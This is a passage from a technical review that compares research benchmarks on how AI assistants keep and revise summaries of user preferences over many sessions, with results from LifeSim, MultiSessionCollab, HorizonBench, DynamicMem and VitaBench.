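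Chance could also account for some of the change across sessions. If Duan and colleagues scored all 120 users on five preferences each, the average for any one session would have a standard error of about two points. So would the fitted change from session 1 to session 10, if the sessions are treated as independent. The true standard error could be smaller or larger, since the paper doesn't give the number of dimensions and the same users appear throughout. Still, a "slight" decline could easily be noise, while a rise of six or seven points would be hard to attribute to chance. The models also generated their text at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which makes the output vary from run to run, and Duan and colleagues mention no repeated runs.

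### The explanation from wrong inferences

Duan and colleagues attribute the exceptions largely to noise that builds up over many conversations. They argue that a model that reasons poorly about a user's profile draws a wrong conclusion from the noise, writes it into the summary and carries it into later sessions. They conclude that modelling a user over the long term takes "stable preference reasoning" as well as retention.

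The mechanism is plausible, since the previous section described models that kept wrong guesses through repeated rewriting. But Duan and colleagues measured only the last step, the accuracy of the labels. They do not report how many entries in the summaries were wrong, how long a wrong entry survived, or whether the models whose scores stayed flat had more of them. They also did not correct a summary by hand to see whether the scores recovered.

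The paper's single-session results offer a partial check. If poor inference were the cause, the models that infer least from one conversation should gain least from memory. Llama3.1-8B, which had the lowest preference recovery of the six, fits this prediction, but the others do not. Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-27B tied at 61.8% preference recovery, and of these two only Qwen3-14B improved with memory. Gemma3-27B did better than Gemma3-12B on all three measures in the table, including avoiding rigid replies, yet Gemma3-12B improved with memory and Gemma3-27B did not.

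Duan and colleagues could answer that the skill they have in mind is weighing a new conversation against an existing summary, which a model may do badly even if it infers preferences well from a single conversation. That may well be right, but they don't measure this skill separately. Their explanation therefore risks being circular, because the only evidence that a model reasons badly over many sessions is that its score did not rise.

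Several other causes would produce the same flat line. The model may drop correct entries when it refines the summary, so that new knowledge only replaces old. It may write a good summary but make little use of it when assigning the labels, or rely on it so heavily that it misses new evidence. In the previous section's model of correction and corruption, a summary that starts near its long-run accuracy stays there, so errors need not accumulate.

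Differences in the conversations could also matter. In the single-session tests, Gemma3-27B ended 34.2% of its replies with a question, compared with 13.7% for Gemma3-12B and 4.9% for Qwen3-14B. If each model also held its own conversations in the memory experiment, the models had different evidence to summarise. But Gemma3-27B was one of the models that failed to gain, which is again unexpected, since it asked the most questions.

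Changing one role at a time would separate these causes. An experimenter could give every model the same transcripts, let one model write the summaries and another read them, or retrain only the writer. In LifeSim, the same model summarised the preferences and labelled them, so a flat line could come from either role. The wording of the instructions may matter just as much. The paper includes more than twenty prompts, but none for writing or refining the summary. Instructions to keep earlier entries would encourage the persistence of errors that Duan and colleagues describe, while instructions to start afresh would encourage forgetting.

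### How far the result reaches

LifeSim's long-horizon tests cover only ten sessions. The full histories exceed 14,000 tokens, which current models can easily read in one go, so the obvious baseline for the summary is the complete transcripts. Duan and colleagues report a comparison only with having no memory. In *DynamicMem*, a user's record runs to about 2.2 million tokens, more than a hundred times as many. A compact memory is more clearly useful at that length, but there are also many more opportunities for rewriting to damage it.

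Longer tests usually have to cut back on something else. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests a personal assistant over 99 sessions, in which some preferences change, but with only four simulated users. LifeSim is better suited to detecting an average difference between models because it has 120 users, but with only ten sessions it is less suited to detecting slow decay.

LifeSim's users never change, so a writer that refused to reconsider a correct entry would never be penalized. In E2Sim, simulated people's goals, plans and knowledge change with what happens to them, and their interests can fade, but their personality and habits stay fixed. Gong and colleagues used this design to study whether simulated lives remain coherent, but they did not use it to test assistants' memories.

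Qwen3-32B plays all the LifeSim users, and it may express a need for autonomy in much the same way whichever user it is playing. That would make the preference easier to recognise than it is among real people. Using a single simulator might also favour assistants from the same model family, though the results show no sign of this, since Qwen3-32B itself is one of the exceptions. Repeating the experiment with a second simulator would show whether the ranking of the models depends on which model plays the users.

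A high recovery score does not guarantee good service. In DynamicMem, the quality of personalised service remained stable even as profiles reconstructed from the same memory got worse. An assistant planning a trip needs the two or three preferences relevant to travel, whereas LifeSim's score counts every dimension equally.

LifeSim also includes a long-horizon experiment without the summary. A user reveals a preference in the first session, and in the last session the assistant has to satisfy it without a reminder, using the earlier conversations themselves. The completion rate for stated requests held steady as the history grew, while the rate for unstated ones clearly declined. This agrees with PrefEval's finding on buried preferences, and Duan and colleagues took some of the preferences in this experiment from PrefEval. The decline is a reason to try a summary, but it is not evidence that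 summaries decay, because the models were reading conversations.

The models are the most dated part of the study. Duan and colleagues included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their single-session tests, but when discussing the memory results they name only open models from 2025 or earlier, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and may write much better summaries. Repeating the experiment with them would take some reconstruction, because the instructions released with the code list seven measures for scoring an assistant, and preference recovery is not among them.

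## Why some models gain more than others

In LifeSim, Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-14B clearly improved with profile memory, while other models from the same families did not. Five explanations could account for a difference like this, and each can be tested experimentally.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model writes poor summaries | It gains more when a better model writes the summary, or when training improves only its writing |
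| It revises them badly | Early gains fade, and a summary written from all sessions at once beats one updated after each session |
| It ignores them when answering | It gains little from a correct list of preferences and goes on breaking them |
| It had little room to improve | It gains little from a correct list because it rarely broke preferences without one |
| The difference is noise | The ranking of models changes when someone repeats the experiment |

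LifeSim couldn't test most of these predictions, because the same model always wrote and read the summary and no model received a correct list of preferences. MultiSessionCollab offers better evidence, because Mehri and colleagues ran each assistant with and without notes, gave one assistant the true preferences, and trained two others to write better notes.

### Gains and losses in MultiSessionCollab

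The 100 simulated users each bring 20 problems from each of five sets: competition mathematics (MATH-500 and the harder MATH-Hard), logic puzzles (LogiQA), questions on many academic subjects (MMLU) and medical exam questions (MedQA). Only the user can see the problem, so the assistant has to ask about it. The user keeps a draft answer and changes it only after a helpful reply that breaks none of the user's preferences.

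Mehri and colleagues use three measures. Task success is the accuracy of the user's final draft. User effort is the number of reminders per session, where a reminder is the user repeating a preference because a reply violated it. Conversation length evidently counts messages from both sides, since sessions stop after ten exchanges but the averages are above ten.

| Model and memory | Task success | Reminders per session | Messages per session |
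|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, no memory | 36.21% | 2.67 | 14.81 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, notes | 35.18% | 2.62 | 14.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, notes after training | 39.64% | 2.01 | 14.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no memory | 34.04% | 2.63 | 15.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, notes | 35.51% | 2.11 | 14.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, notes after training | 36.75% | 1.85 | 14.36 |
| gpt-oss-20b, no memory | 42.35% | 3.00 | 15.42 |
| gpt-oss-20b, notes | 45.47% | 2.65 | 14.17 |
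| Llama-3.3-70B, no memory | 41.78% | 2.98 | 15.96 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, notes | 46.38% | 1.96 | 14.53 |

Notes raised Llama-3.3-70B's success by 4.6 points and cut the reminders its users gave by a third. Qwen-2.5-7B's success fell by 1.03 points, and its users repeated themselves almost as often as before. Its success dropped on four of the five problem sets, most on MMLU. The gains of gpt-oss-20b were also uneven, and on MedQA its reminders rose from 3.26 to 3.76 per session with notes.

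A lack of room to improve doesn't explain this pattern. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are similar in size and had almost the same number of reminders before they had notes, yet notes reduced reminders by 0.52 per session for Llama and only 0.05 for Qwen. The two models with the highest success before they had notes also gained the most. Reminders are a better measure than success for this comparison because success also depends on mathematical and medical skill. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 11.5% of the MATH-Hard problems without memory, and a note about a user's formatting preferences won't improve its algebra.

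Noise is harder to rule out for the smaller differences. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, ran a version of the benchmark on mathematics and programming problems with Llama-3.1-8B, 60 users and 60 sessions per user. Users had 43 preferences on average. The success rate was 54.4% with notes and 54.3% without, so the gain of 1.47 points in the original study almost disappeared. Users still wrote 11% less when the assistant had notes, which suggests that the saving in effort is the more robust result.

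Hao and colleagues also compared these notes with their own retrieval system, which scored 0.9 points higher. A paired test gave p = 0.276, which implies a standard error of about 1.5 points over 3,600 sessions. For the 10,000 sessions in the original study, the standard error would be roughly one point. The loss for Qwen-2.5-7B and the gain for Llama-3.1-8B could therefore both be due to chance, but gains of 3.1 and 4.6 points are unlikely to be.

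There is no sign in the session-by-session results that repeated revision ruined the notes. For each session, Mehri and colleagues plot the difference between Llama-3.3-70B with and without notes, which should largely cancel out the effect of harder problems. The reductions in reminders and messages grew fastest in the first five sessions and levelled off over the last ten. The advantage in success also tended to rise, although it was close to zero in some sessions.

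In the benchmark, however, a preference that the writer drops soon comes up again, because each user has only three preferences and objects openly whenever a reply breaks one. This corresponds to a high value of p in the earlier model of correction and corruption. LifeSim's users object only mildly and seldom state a preference outright, so a bad rewrite can do harm for longer.

### What an assistant does with the true preferences

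Mehri and colleagues also gave Llama-3.3-70B the same list of preference descriptions that the simulator receives. Its success rate, averaged over the five problem sets, was 46.3% with this true list and 46.4% with its own notes. The researchers suggest that the notes made up for starting empty by recording when each preference applied and how to satisfy it. But the model needed fewer reminders with the true list in every problem set, averaging 1.61 per session compared with 1.96 with notes. The notes achieved about three-quarters of the reduction in reminders that the true list did.

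Simulated users still had to remind the assistant of their preferences an average of 1.61 times per session, even though those preferences were in its prompt from the first message. Some preferences, such as a limit of three sentences per reply, also make the work harder. The same model solved 62.3% of the problems in conversation when the users had no preferences, and 41.8% when they did. Notes recovered less than a quarter of that loss.

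Difficulty in applying preferences therefore limits how much any memory can help. It is unclear whether this also explains why models differ, because Mehri and colleagues report the test with the true preference list only for Llama-3.3-70B. If Qwen-2.5-7B had also received the list, a large gain would have suggested that its notes were the problem, while a small gain would have suggested that it had trouble using them.

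The content of the memory mattered even when the same model answered. With the fact store Mem0, Llama-3.3-70B reached 43.3% success and 2.19 reminders, better than without memory but worse than with its own notes. Mem0 tended to store facts about the problem instead of how the user wanted to be helped. In one case it recorded that evaluating communication with parents was a crucial step, which gives no guidance on how to address this user. Mem0 also shows the model only a selection of its entries, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of what was written to memory.

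### Training a model to write better notes

Mehri and colleagues trained the two smallest models in two stages. First, Llama-3.3-70B played both user and assistant in 10,000 sessions, with users and problems that do not appear in the test. After each session, it wrote a reflection, a note of what the user had wanted. The smaller models learned to imitate these examples.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For each conversation, the model wrote eight reflections. A judge model received every message in which the user had repeated a preference, together with a reference reflection, and scored each attempt from 0 to 3. Full marks required a reflection to cover all the preferences, give usable advice and invent nothing. The reward was

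R(r, ε) = R<sub>coverage</sub>(r, ε) + R<sub>format</sub>(r)

where r is the reflection, ε is the set of messages in which the user repeated a preference, and the second term rewards a correct layout. The simulator's complaints mark what the reflection should contain, so nobody has to label the conversations by hand.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the eight attempts with one another. In its standard form, attempt i receives the advantage

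A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − mean(R)) / sd(R)

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If four reflections earn a reward of 3 and four earn 1, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that conversation.

Before training, memory lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's success by 1.03 points; after training, memory raised it by 3.43. Llama-3.1-8B improved less, with its gain from memory rising from 1.47 points to 2.71. The gap in reminders per session between the two models shrank from 0.51 to 0.16. Training rewarded only the reflections, so this is good evidence that much of the original gap came from what the models wrote down.

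The evidence would be stronger if the experiment had changed only the model that writes the notes. The trained model apparently also talked to the users, because Mehri and colleagues report that training tended to damage other abilities, including response generation, and that they chose the settings carefully to limit this. Training could therefore have changed how the model reads its notes. The paper does not include scores for the trained models without memory, which would have revealed any general change. The trained models may also have learned which preferences to expect, if the training and test users' preferences both came from the benchmark's list of about twenty.

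The reward barely measures how well a model revises what it has already recorded, because it checks a reflection against complaints from the latest session. If a model dropped an old preference that the user had no reason to repeat in that session, its coverage score would barely fall. Qwen's recovery is therefore more likely to come from recording new preferences than from keeping old ones.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, isolated the writer more cleanly. They trained Qwen3-8B to write preference summaries and tested it with a separate, unchanged Qwen3-8B as reader. The reward r(P) for a summary P was the probability that a downstream model, given the summary, assigned to the option the user had actually chosen. An early summary P<sub>1</sub> also earned credit for the later summaries P<sub>2</sub> built on it:

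R(P<sub>1</sub>) = r(P<sub>1</sub>) + γ × average of R(P<sub>2</sub>)

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later summaries count. On nine tests that involved recommending items and choosing or writing replies, training raised the average score from 72.1% to 75.1% when the writer summarised the whole history at once, and from 71.2% to 73.2% when it updated the summary in steps. The reader stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the summaries.

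### Swapping writers and readers

A swap experiment separates a model's skill at writing memories from its skill at using them. Let A(w, r) be the accuracy when model w writes the memory and model r answers from it. Models differ as writers if accuracy changes with w while r stays fixed, and as readers if it changes with r while w stays fixed. A model that scores best with its own notes may just be better at interpreting its own phrasing.

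In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) ran this test on 48 invented histories, with 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so a model could not guess them from general knowledge.

| | Llama-3.1-8B answers | Qwen2.5-7B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B wrote the notes | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B wrote the notes | 47.5% | 47.2% |

Changing the model that wrote the notes moved accuracy by 10 or 13 points, while changing the model that read them moved it by less than 4. Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, so the advantage did not come from familiar phrasing. Goyal and Ray supplied the missing evidence at different stages and attributed about 80% of the lost accuracy to the writing of the notes. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer, and Llama's kept 64.5%.

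The result was reversed in MultiSessionCollab, where Qwen-2.5-7B gained nothing from its notes before training and Llama-3.1-8B saved its users effort. The two studies used different versions of Qwen, and the version in the swap can read up to a million tokens. Still, the reversal suggests that writing good notes is not one general skill. A model may copy facts faithfully but fail to record that a user is tired of long replies.

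Liu and colleagues carried out a swap with preference summaries, using five models to write them and two to read them. The table shows their results averaged over four equally weighted groups of tasks. AlignXplore+ is the model they trained to write summaries, and AlignXplore is an earlier model for the same purpose.

| Writer | Qwen2.5-7B reads | GPT-OSS-20B reads |
|---|---|---|
| AlignXplore | 66.9% | 69.2% |
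| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.5% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| AlignXplore+ | 73.6% | 75.9% |

The choice of writer again made more difference than the choice of reader, about 7 points compared with at most 2.4. Some individual tasks showed much larger effects than these averages, though. In choosing replies for users in the AlignX data, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.4% with its own summaries, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.9% with the same summaries. A summary's usefulness can therefore depend on the combination of reader and task.

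A stronger writer doesn't always help, and whether it does seems to depend on what kind of memory it has to write. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) replaced a Llama writer with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept Llama as the reader. On arithmetic problems, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.88 when the memory was a summary. With fact extraction in the style of Mem0, it fell from 0.25 to 0.12, and the memories contained more invented numbers. The comparison has only 24 runs per condition, so the fall could be due to chance, but the contrast between the two designs is large.

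A model that writes better summaries can't make much difference if the task hardly needs them. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) swapped two summary-writing models in a preregistered test and ruled out any effect above 0.038 on its usefulness scale. But the summaries in that test had almost no effect on performance, so there was little for a better writer to improve.

### Where the reader matters

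The choice of model matters more when the stored memories contain more useful information. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) gave the same stored memories from six systems to a Gemini model and to Qwen3-32B. With memories from A-MEM, Gemini scored 88.4 and Qwen 72.8, but with memories from Mem0, both scored 41.5. The six systems ranked in nearly the same order with both models, which suggests that the stored memories limit how well an assistant can perform and the model determines how close it gets to that limit.

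The form of a note can also affect whether a small model follows it. When Hao and colleagues put every extracted preference into Llama-3.1-8B's prompt as structured rules, its success rate fell from 54.3% without memory to 50.9%. They report that the model often treated such rules as background data and followed notes in ordinary prose more readily. Extraction errors may also have contributed, since only 37.7% of the preferences their extractor produced in a separate test were correct.

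Stronger models have less trouble using correct information, at least when answering questions. In *AMemGym* (2026), every model tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored above 0.8 when its prompt stated the user's true situation. Most fell below half that level when they had to rely on a long conversation. The high scores are compatible with Llama-3.3-70B's repeated lapses in MultiSessionCollab, since choosing an answer that fits a user is easier than keeping to a style in every reply.

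*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, pairing each of three writers (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash) with each of four readers on 1,540 factual questions. All twelve combinations scored between 90.1% and 93.3%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so most of the differences are too small to interpret. The reader could also consult the original conversations, which can make up for a poor summary, so the similar scores don't show that recent models write equally good summaries. In a separate test with GPT-6 Luna, removing access to the originals lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 80.3%.

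### Revision as a separate skill

A swap does not show whether a model records sessions badly or spoils good notes later. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) comes closer, with evidence that a model can understand each event and still lose most of what it needs when it rewrites its own record. Its test model read 35,743 of 35,744 event-log lines correctly when shown one line at a time. But when the same model kept a running record of such logs, the final record mentioned the item needed to answer the question in only 8 of 80 runs, because the model had dropped items it judged inactive. The records had room for more, since they used only 171 of the 256 tokens allowed.

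The ability to revise also differs greatly between models. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could update facts drawn from many records after those records changed. One such fact was a list of important contacts, defined as people the user had met with a certain number of times recently. With every relevant record in view, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% of the changed items right and Qwen3.5-9B only 7.1%, so missing evidence can't explain the gap. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary preferences, because counting meetings is harder than recording that a user likes trains.

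The results of Liu and colleagues support this. With one fixed reader, writers scored at most about two points lower when they updated a preference summary in steps than when they summarised the whole history at once. The choice of writer made a difference of up to 12 points. Liu and colleagues say they do not know how their method would perform on extremely long histories, where small losses from each update could add up.

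### Ranking the explanations

Poor writing is the best-supported explanation and the only one that both training and swap experiments support. Two of those experiments used preference summaries. The evidence comes mostly from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the gap between the models that currently write best may be much narrower.

Poor revision ranks second among the explanations. Some models clearly lose information that they had interpreted correctly, and *MemShift* shows a very large difference between a small model and a strong one. However, the tests with the largest effects did not involve preferences. A decisive test would have several models start from the same correct summary and revise it over many sessions, with one fixed model reading all the resulting summaries.

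Ignoring the summary ranks third as an explanation of the differences between models, although it may account for more of the total error than its rank suggests. Llama-3.3-70B gained the most from notes in MultiSessionCollab but still broke preferences that were in its context. In the swaps, models usually differed less as readers than as writers, but most of the swaps tested facts or choices. Readers may differ more when they have to follow a preference throughout a conversation.

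Noise ranks fourth overall as an explanation because it can't plausibly account for the larger gaps in MultiSessionCollab or in the swaps. It more plausibly explains LifeSim's slight declines, which come from far fewer sessions and have no reported repeats.

Lack of room to improve is the least supported explanation for why some models gained less than others. Models that started with similar numbers of reminders gained very different amounts, and training gave Qwen-2.5-7B a benefit it had been missing. This explanation could become more important as models improve, since an assistant that infers what a user wants within the first few messages will have less to gain from notes.

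## Tests in which the user's preferences change

LifeSim's users have fixed preferences, which favours a memory that never revises what it has learned. A test with changing preferences can also give such a memory a high score if it reports only an average. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, each simulated user has 28 preferences about how the assistant should behave, five of which change over four months. A memory that learned all 28 at the start and never updated them would still be right about 23, or 82%, at the end.

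An outdated memory can be worse than none. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent choosing tools and reversed the right choice partway through. After the reversal, an agent whose memory kept every entry succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent without memory. Fixed rules, not a language model, made the choices, so these rates are weak evidence about assistants, but the condition behind them is general. Old entries do net harm when ξη > b, where ξ is the chance that an outdated entry reaches the model, η is the chance that the model follows it, and b is the benefit of the entries that still hold.

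This harm is hard to avoid because the same caution that keeps a true preference in the summary also makes it slower to recognize a change. Suppose Nadia flies on one trip in five while she prefers trains, and on four in five after her taste changes. The summary writer sees only her bookings and has to decide how many flights in a row justify replacing "prefers trains". If she flies with probability p on each trip, the average wait for r flights in a row is (1 − p<sup>r</sup>) / ((1 − p)p<sup>r</sup>) trips.

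| The writer replaces the entry after | Average trips before it drops a preference she still holds | Average trips before it notices a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 flight | 5 | 1.3 |
| 2 flights in a row | 30 | 2.8 |
| 3 flights in a row | 155 | 4.8 |

The most cautious writer rarely loses a true preference, but if Nadia travels every three months, she will get outdated advice for more than a year after her preference changes. A test in which users' preferences never change measures only the middle column, where never revising is best. Clearer evidence eases the conflict, since one session is enough to justify a revision if Nadia says she no longer likes trains.

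### Changes that users imply but never state

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested the case in which the user gives no such statement. It simulated 360 users, each with six months of conversations averaging about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens. A life event, such as a new job or an illness, has a 15% chance of changing a user's preferences. When it does, two to five related preferences change together. The user then mentions the event to the assistant without naming the new preferences, although later conversations sometimes express them.

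The 15% comes from a 13-week study in which 160 real people rated six of their own preferences before an event they had planned and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. With a threshold of two points, the rate would be 45.7%. Some of the movement may also be ordinary fluctuation. Ratings from cancelled events could have been used to estimate how much, but the calibration leaves them out. If the rate is roughly right, most life events should leave a preference summary unchanged, and a writer that revised it after every piece of news would do more harm than good.

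One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September she is getting over a breakup and likes the assistant to comfort her with stories and imagery. Her restaurant then burns down, the community helps to rebuild it, and it wins a heritage award. By November, her hidden profile lists a preference for step-by-step plans when she needs support. In December, nervous before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost. The model has to choose among five replies. The correct reply is a three-step plan for the debate. A story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall matches her outdated September preference. The other three replies offer reflective questions, quick tips and sympathy.

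A fire and an award may not imply a taste for plans. Li and colleagues checked this on 60 questions by showing three annotators the earlier preference and the user's messages about the event. The majority picked the intended new preference on 86.7% of the questions. People can therefore usually make the inference when shown the relevant conversation, which is much easier than noticing it unprompted among thousands of turns.

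The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only the questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the history, which was 9.4% of the candidates. This favours questions whose right answer a model is unlikely to choose without information about the user. When they also kept questions that only three or four of the five had missed, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points.

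All 25 models in the benchmark did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was only 2.7 points (25.1% against 27.9%). When models answered wrongly about a changed preference, they chose the outdated one 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. That excess comes almost entirely from the histories written by OpenAI's o3, where the rate was 38.2%. In histories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, it was 25.7% and 24.6%, which is close to chance. Across the whole benchmark, choosing outdated preferences therefore explains only a small part of the models' low scores on these questions.

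The outdated preference explains more of the wrong answers when it is easier to find. In a separate set of shorter histories, where users had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, the gap widened to 5.7 points and the outdated preference accounted for 47.7% of wrong answers. A model that finds the old statement more reliably will also repeat it more often, unless it detects that the statement no longer applies.

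The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tested two of the newest models on 200 questions. They cut each history to the relevant conversations, about 5,300 tokens, which removed nearly all of the need to search. GPT-6 Astra still scored only 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models had failed to infer the change from the conversations they were given.

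Even with that sentence, GPT-6 Astra got about half of the questions wrong, so failure to infer the change can't explain all of its errors. Some of the remaining errors may come from the replies themselves. When the two models read one reply at a time and named the preference it expressed, their answers matched the benchmark's label about 82% of the time.

### Whether retrieval or notes recover the loss

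When Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten retrieved turns, chosen by keyword matching, similarity of meaning or recency, Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%. Keyword matching found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of the questions, compared with 22.1% for a random selection of the same size. A question can share few words with the relevant conversation, as when a user who has described a restaurant fire later asks for confidence before a debate.

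GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with the fact store Mem0 and 19.3% with the full history. This comparison is weak evidence of how well Mem0 preserves information, because GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing even with the full history.

A further test on the 200 shortened histories was closer to using a preference summary. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon first wrote notes of up to 400 words about the user, with instructions to record any preference that had changed and why. They then answered from the notes alone. Both models scored lower than when they read the conversations. GPT-6 Astra dropped 5.5 points to 21.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon dropped 16 points to 42.0%. Gemini 4 Argon also chose the outdated preference more often, on 63 questions instead of 47, while GPT-6 Astra's count changed little.

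Since each model wrote its notes only once, repeated rewriting can't explain the loss. The model writing the notes had to work out how the fire affected Mei Ling Chen's taste in advice, without being told that a question about it would follow. If it recorded only "likes comforting stories", the model answering from the notes could not recover the change. A model writing notes in deployment would face a harder task, because it would also have to pick out the few conversations that mattered.

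Notes did better than the full history in MultiSessionCollab. Users there objected openly to mistakes, so writing the notes mainly meant copying down what they had said. Summaries seem to work much better for recording stated preferences than for inferring unstated ones.

### Keeping old facts while adopting new ones

*DynamicMem* draws its evidence from what users do, using 15 months of records from ten simulated users across 16 applications, including email, shopping and fitness apps. The users' profiles contain attributes (such as a gym membership), habits (a weekly budget review) and preferences (detailed reading over short videos), and all three change with the seasons and life events. After every quarter, the researchers gave each memory system two kinds of task. In reconstruction tasks, the system had to fill in blanks in the user's current profile. In service tasks, it had to act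 on the profile in a situation that didn't mention it, such as setting search filters.

The systems store these records in different ways. Plain retrieval searches the raw records, and HippoRAG2 links separate facts in a graph. A-Mem writes linked notes, MemoryOS summarises batches of records at several levels, and SimpleMem repeatedly merges similar memories. The table shows how many points each system gained or lost between the first checkpoint, at three months, and the last, at 15 months.

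| System | Whole profile | Preferences only | Service tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | −4.4 | −11.3 | +2.8 |
| HippoRAG2 | −6.6 | −15.9 | +4.0 |
| A-Mem | −8.9 | −26.5 | +4.9 |
| MemoryOS | −14.2 | −25.2 | +1.2 |
| SimpleMem | −16.7 | −23.6 | −1.5 |

Preferences declined far more than the profile as a whole. The systems that kept records separate lost the least, while the two that condensed them most lost the most overall. Preference summaries condense more than any of these systems, so they may lose even more.

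The researchers argue that service scores stayed roughly level because a longer history contains more material resembling any given situation, while a question about one profile entry may depend on a single record that becomes harder to find. Service tasks based on habits also had little room to fall, since they scored only 5–10% throughout the comparison.

To distinguish retention from updating, the researchers scored facts that had stayed true since the first quarter separately from facts that had just changed. No system was best at both. A-Mem was the best at retaining habits, and its score rose by 5.7 points between the second checkpoint and the last. But over the same period its accuracy on preferences that had just changed fell from 89% to 39%, while HippoRAG2's fell only from 88% to 63%. There were 383 changes, or about 32 for each category at each checkpoint, so small differences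 between systems mean little, but a fall of 50 points is far too large to be noise.

A-Mem and SimpleMem handle repetition differently, which greatly affects what they retain. Each time a habit recurs, A-Mem adds a linked note that reaffirms it, so a longer history makes the habit easier to find. SimpleMem merges similar records into a summary, in which frequent activities can displace anything the user mentioned only once. For example, a single email was the only evidence that one user preferred in-depth technical white papers and webinars. SimpleMem answered correctly about this preference at the first three checkpoints, but by the fourth, accumulating records about workshops and cooking had displaced the email. At the fifth, the answer described only hands-on learning. SimpleMem lost about 12 points on retaining preferences, more than any other system.

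The researchers attribute A-Mem's trouble with changed preferences to the way it merges new statements into existing notes, which makes old and new harder to tell apart as material builds up. HippoRAG2 and plain retrieval store the old and new statements separately. These explanations fit the results, but nobody has confirmed them by switching off one mechanism at a time.

A preference summary could fail in both ways. Nadia might mention only once that she needs a quiet hotel room, and the summary might lose this after a dozen sessions about letters and recipes. If her taste in travel changed, the writer might merge the old and new preferences into "enjoys trains and flights", which would not help in planning a trip.

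The researchers also had a judge model look for the source of failures by reading the evidence cited for 300 imperfect answers for each system and kind of task. The judge found the evidence complete and unambiguous in only 2–7% of cases, so the researchers attribute over 93% of failures to what the memory delivered. They conclude that improving memory would help much more than improving the model that answers.

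That figure probably overstates the share of errors caused by the memory. The judge saw only the evidence cited with each answer, so it could attribute an error to the memory when the answering model had overlooked a useful record. The method could also misclassify failures on the habit tasks. The systems scored 52–57% when asked about a named habit, but 5–10% when the assistant had to realise that "Sunday 9:15, coffee just poured" called for a reminder about the budget review. The researchers say that this is not a memory failure, because the habit was in the memory, but their method would count it as one if the search found nothing about the budget.

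### A rewritten summary against retrieval

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a preference summary directly. Its 56 simulated users order food, visit shops and book travel, and their histories average more than four years and 2,093 recorded actions. Between tasks, preferences can appear, change or lapse, and about a fifth of the actions are misleading, such as orders placed for someone else. The summary method is a form of profile memory under another name. Before each task, the model rewrites its summary to include the new records, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The retrieval system stores raw records and returns up to eight passages similar to the request.

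The table gives results for five of the models. The average score is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the consistent score is the share of tasks for which all four attempts succeeded.

| Model | Full history, average | Summary, average | Retrieval, average | Summary, consistent | Retrieval, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% | 25.9% | 29.9% |
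| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2% | 44.9% | 43.0% | 25.5% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 42.1% | 41.0% | 20.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1% | 37.8% | 32.0% | 13.8% | 10.9% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 27.0% | 26.1% | 7.3% | 9.1% |

The summary had a higher average score than retrieval for most models, usually by less than four points. Chen and colleagues write that most models did worse with memory than with the full history, but their figures show that about half the models did better with the summary than with the full history. Weaker models tended to improve, probably because they no longer had to read a long and noisy history. The six highest scores with the full history all fell when the same model used a summary. As models get better at reading long histories, a summary may therefore become more useful for saving computation than for improving answers.

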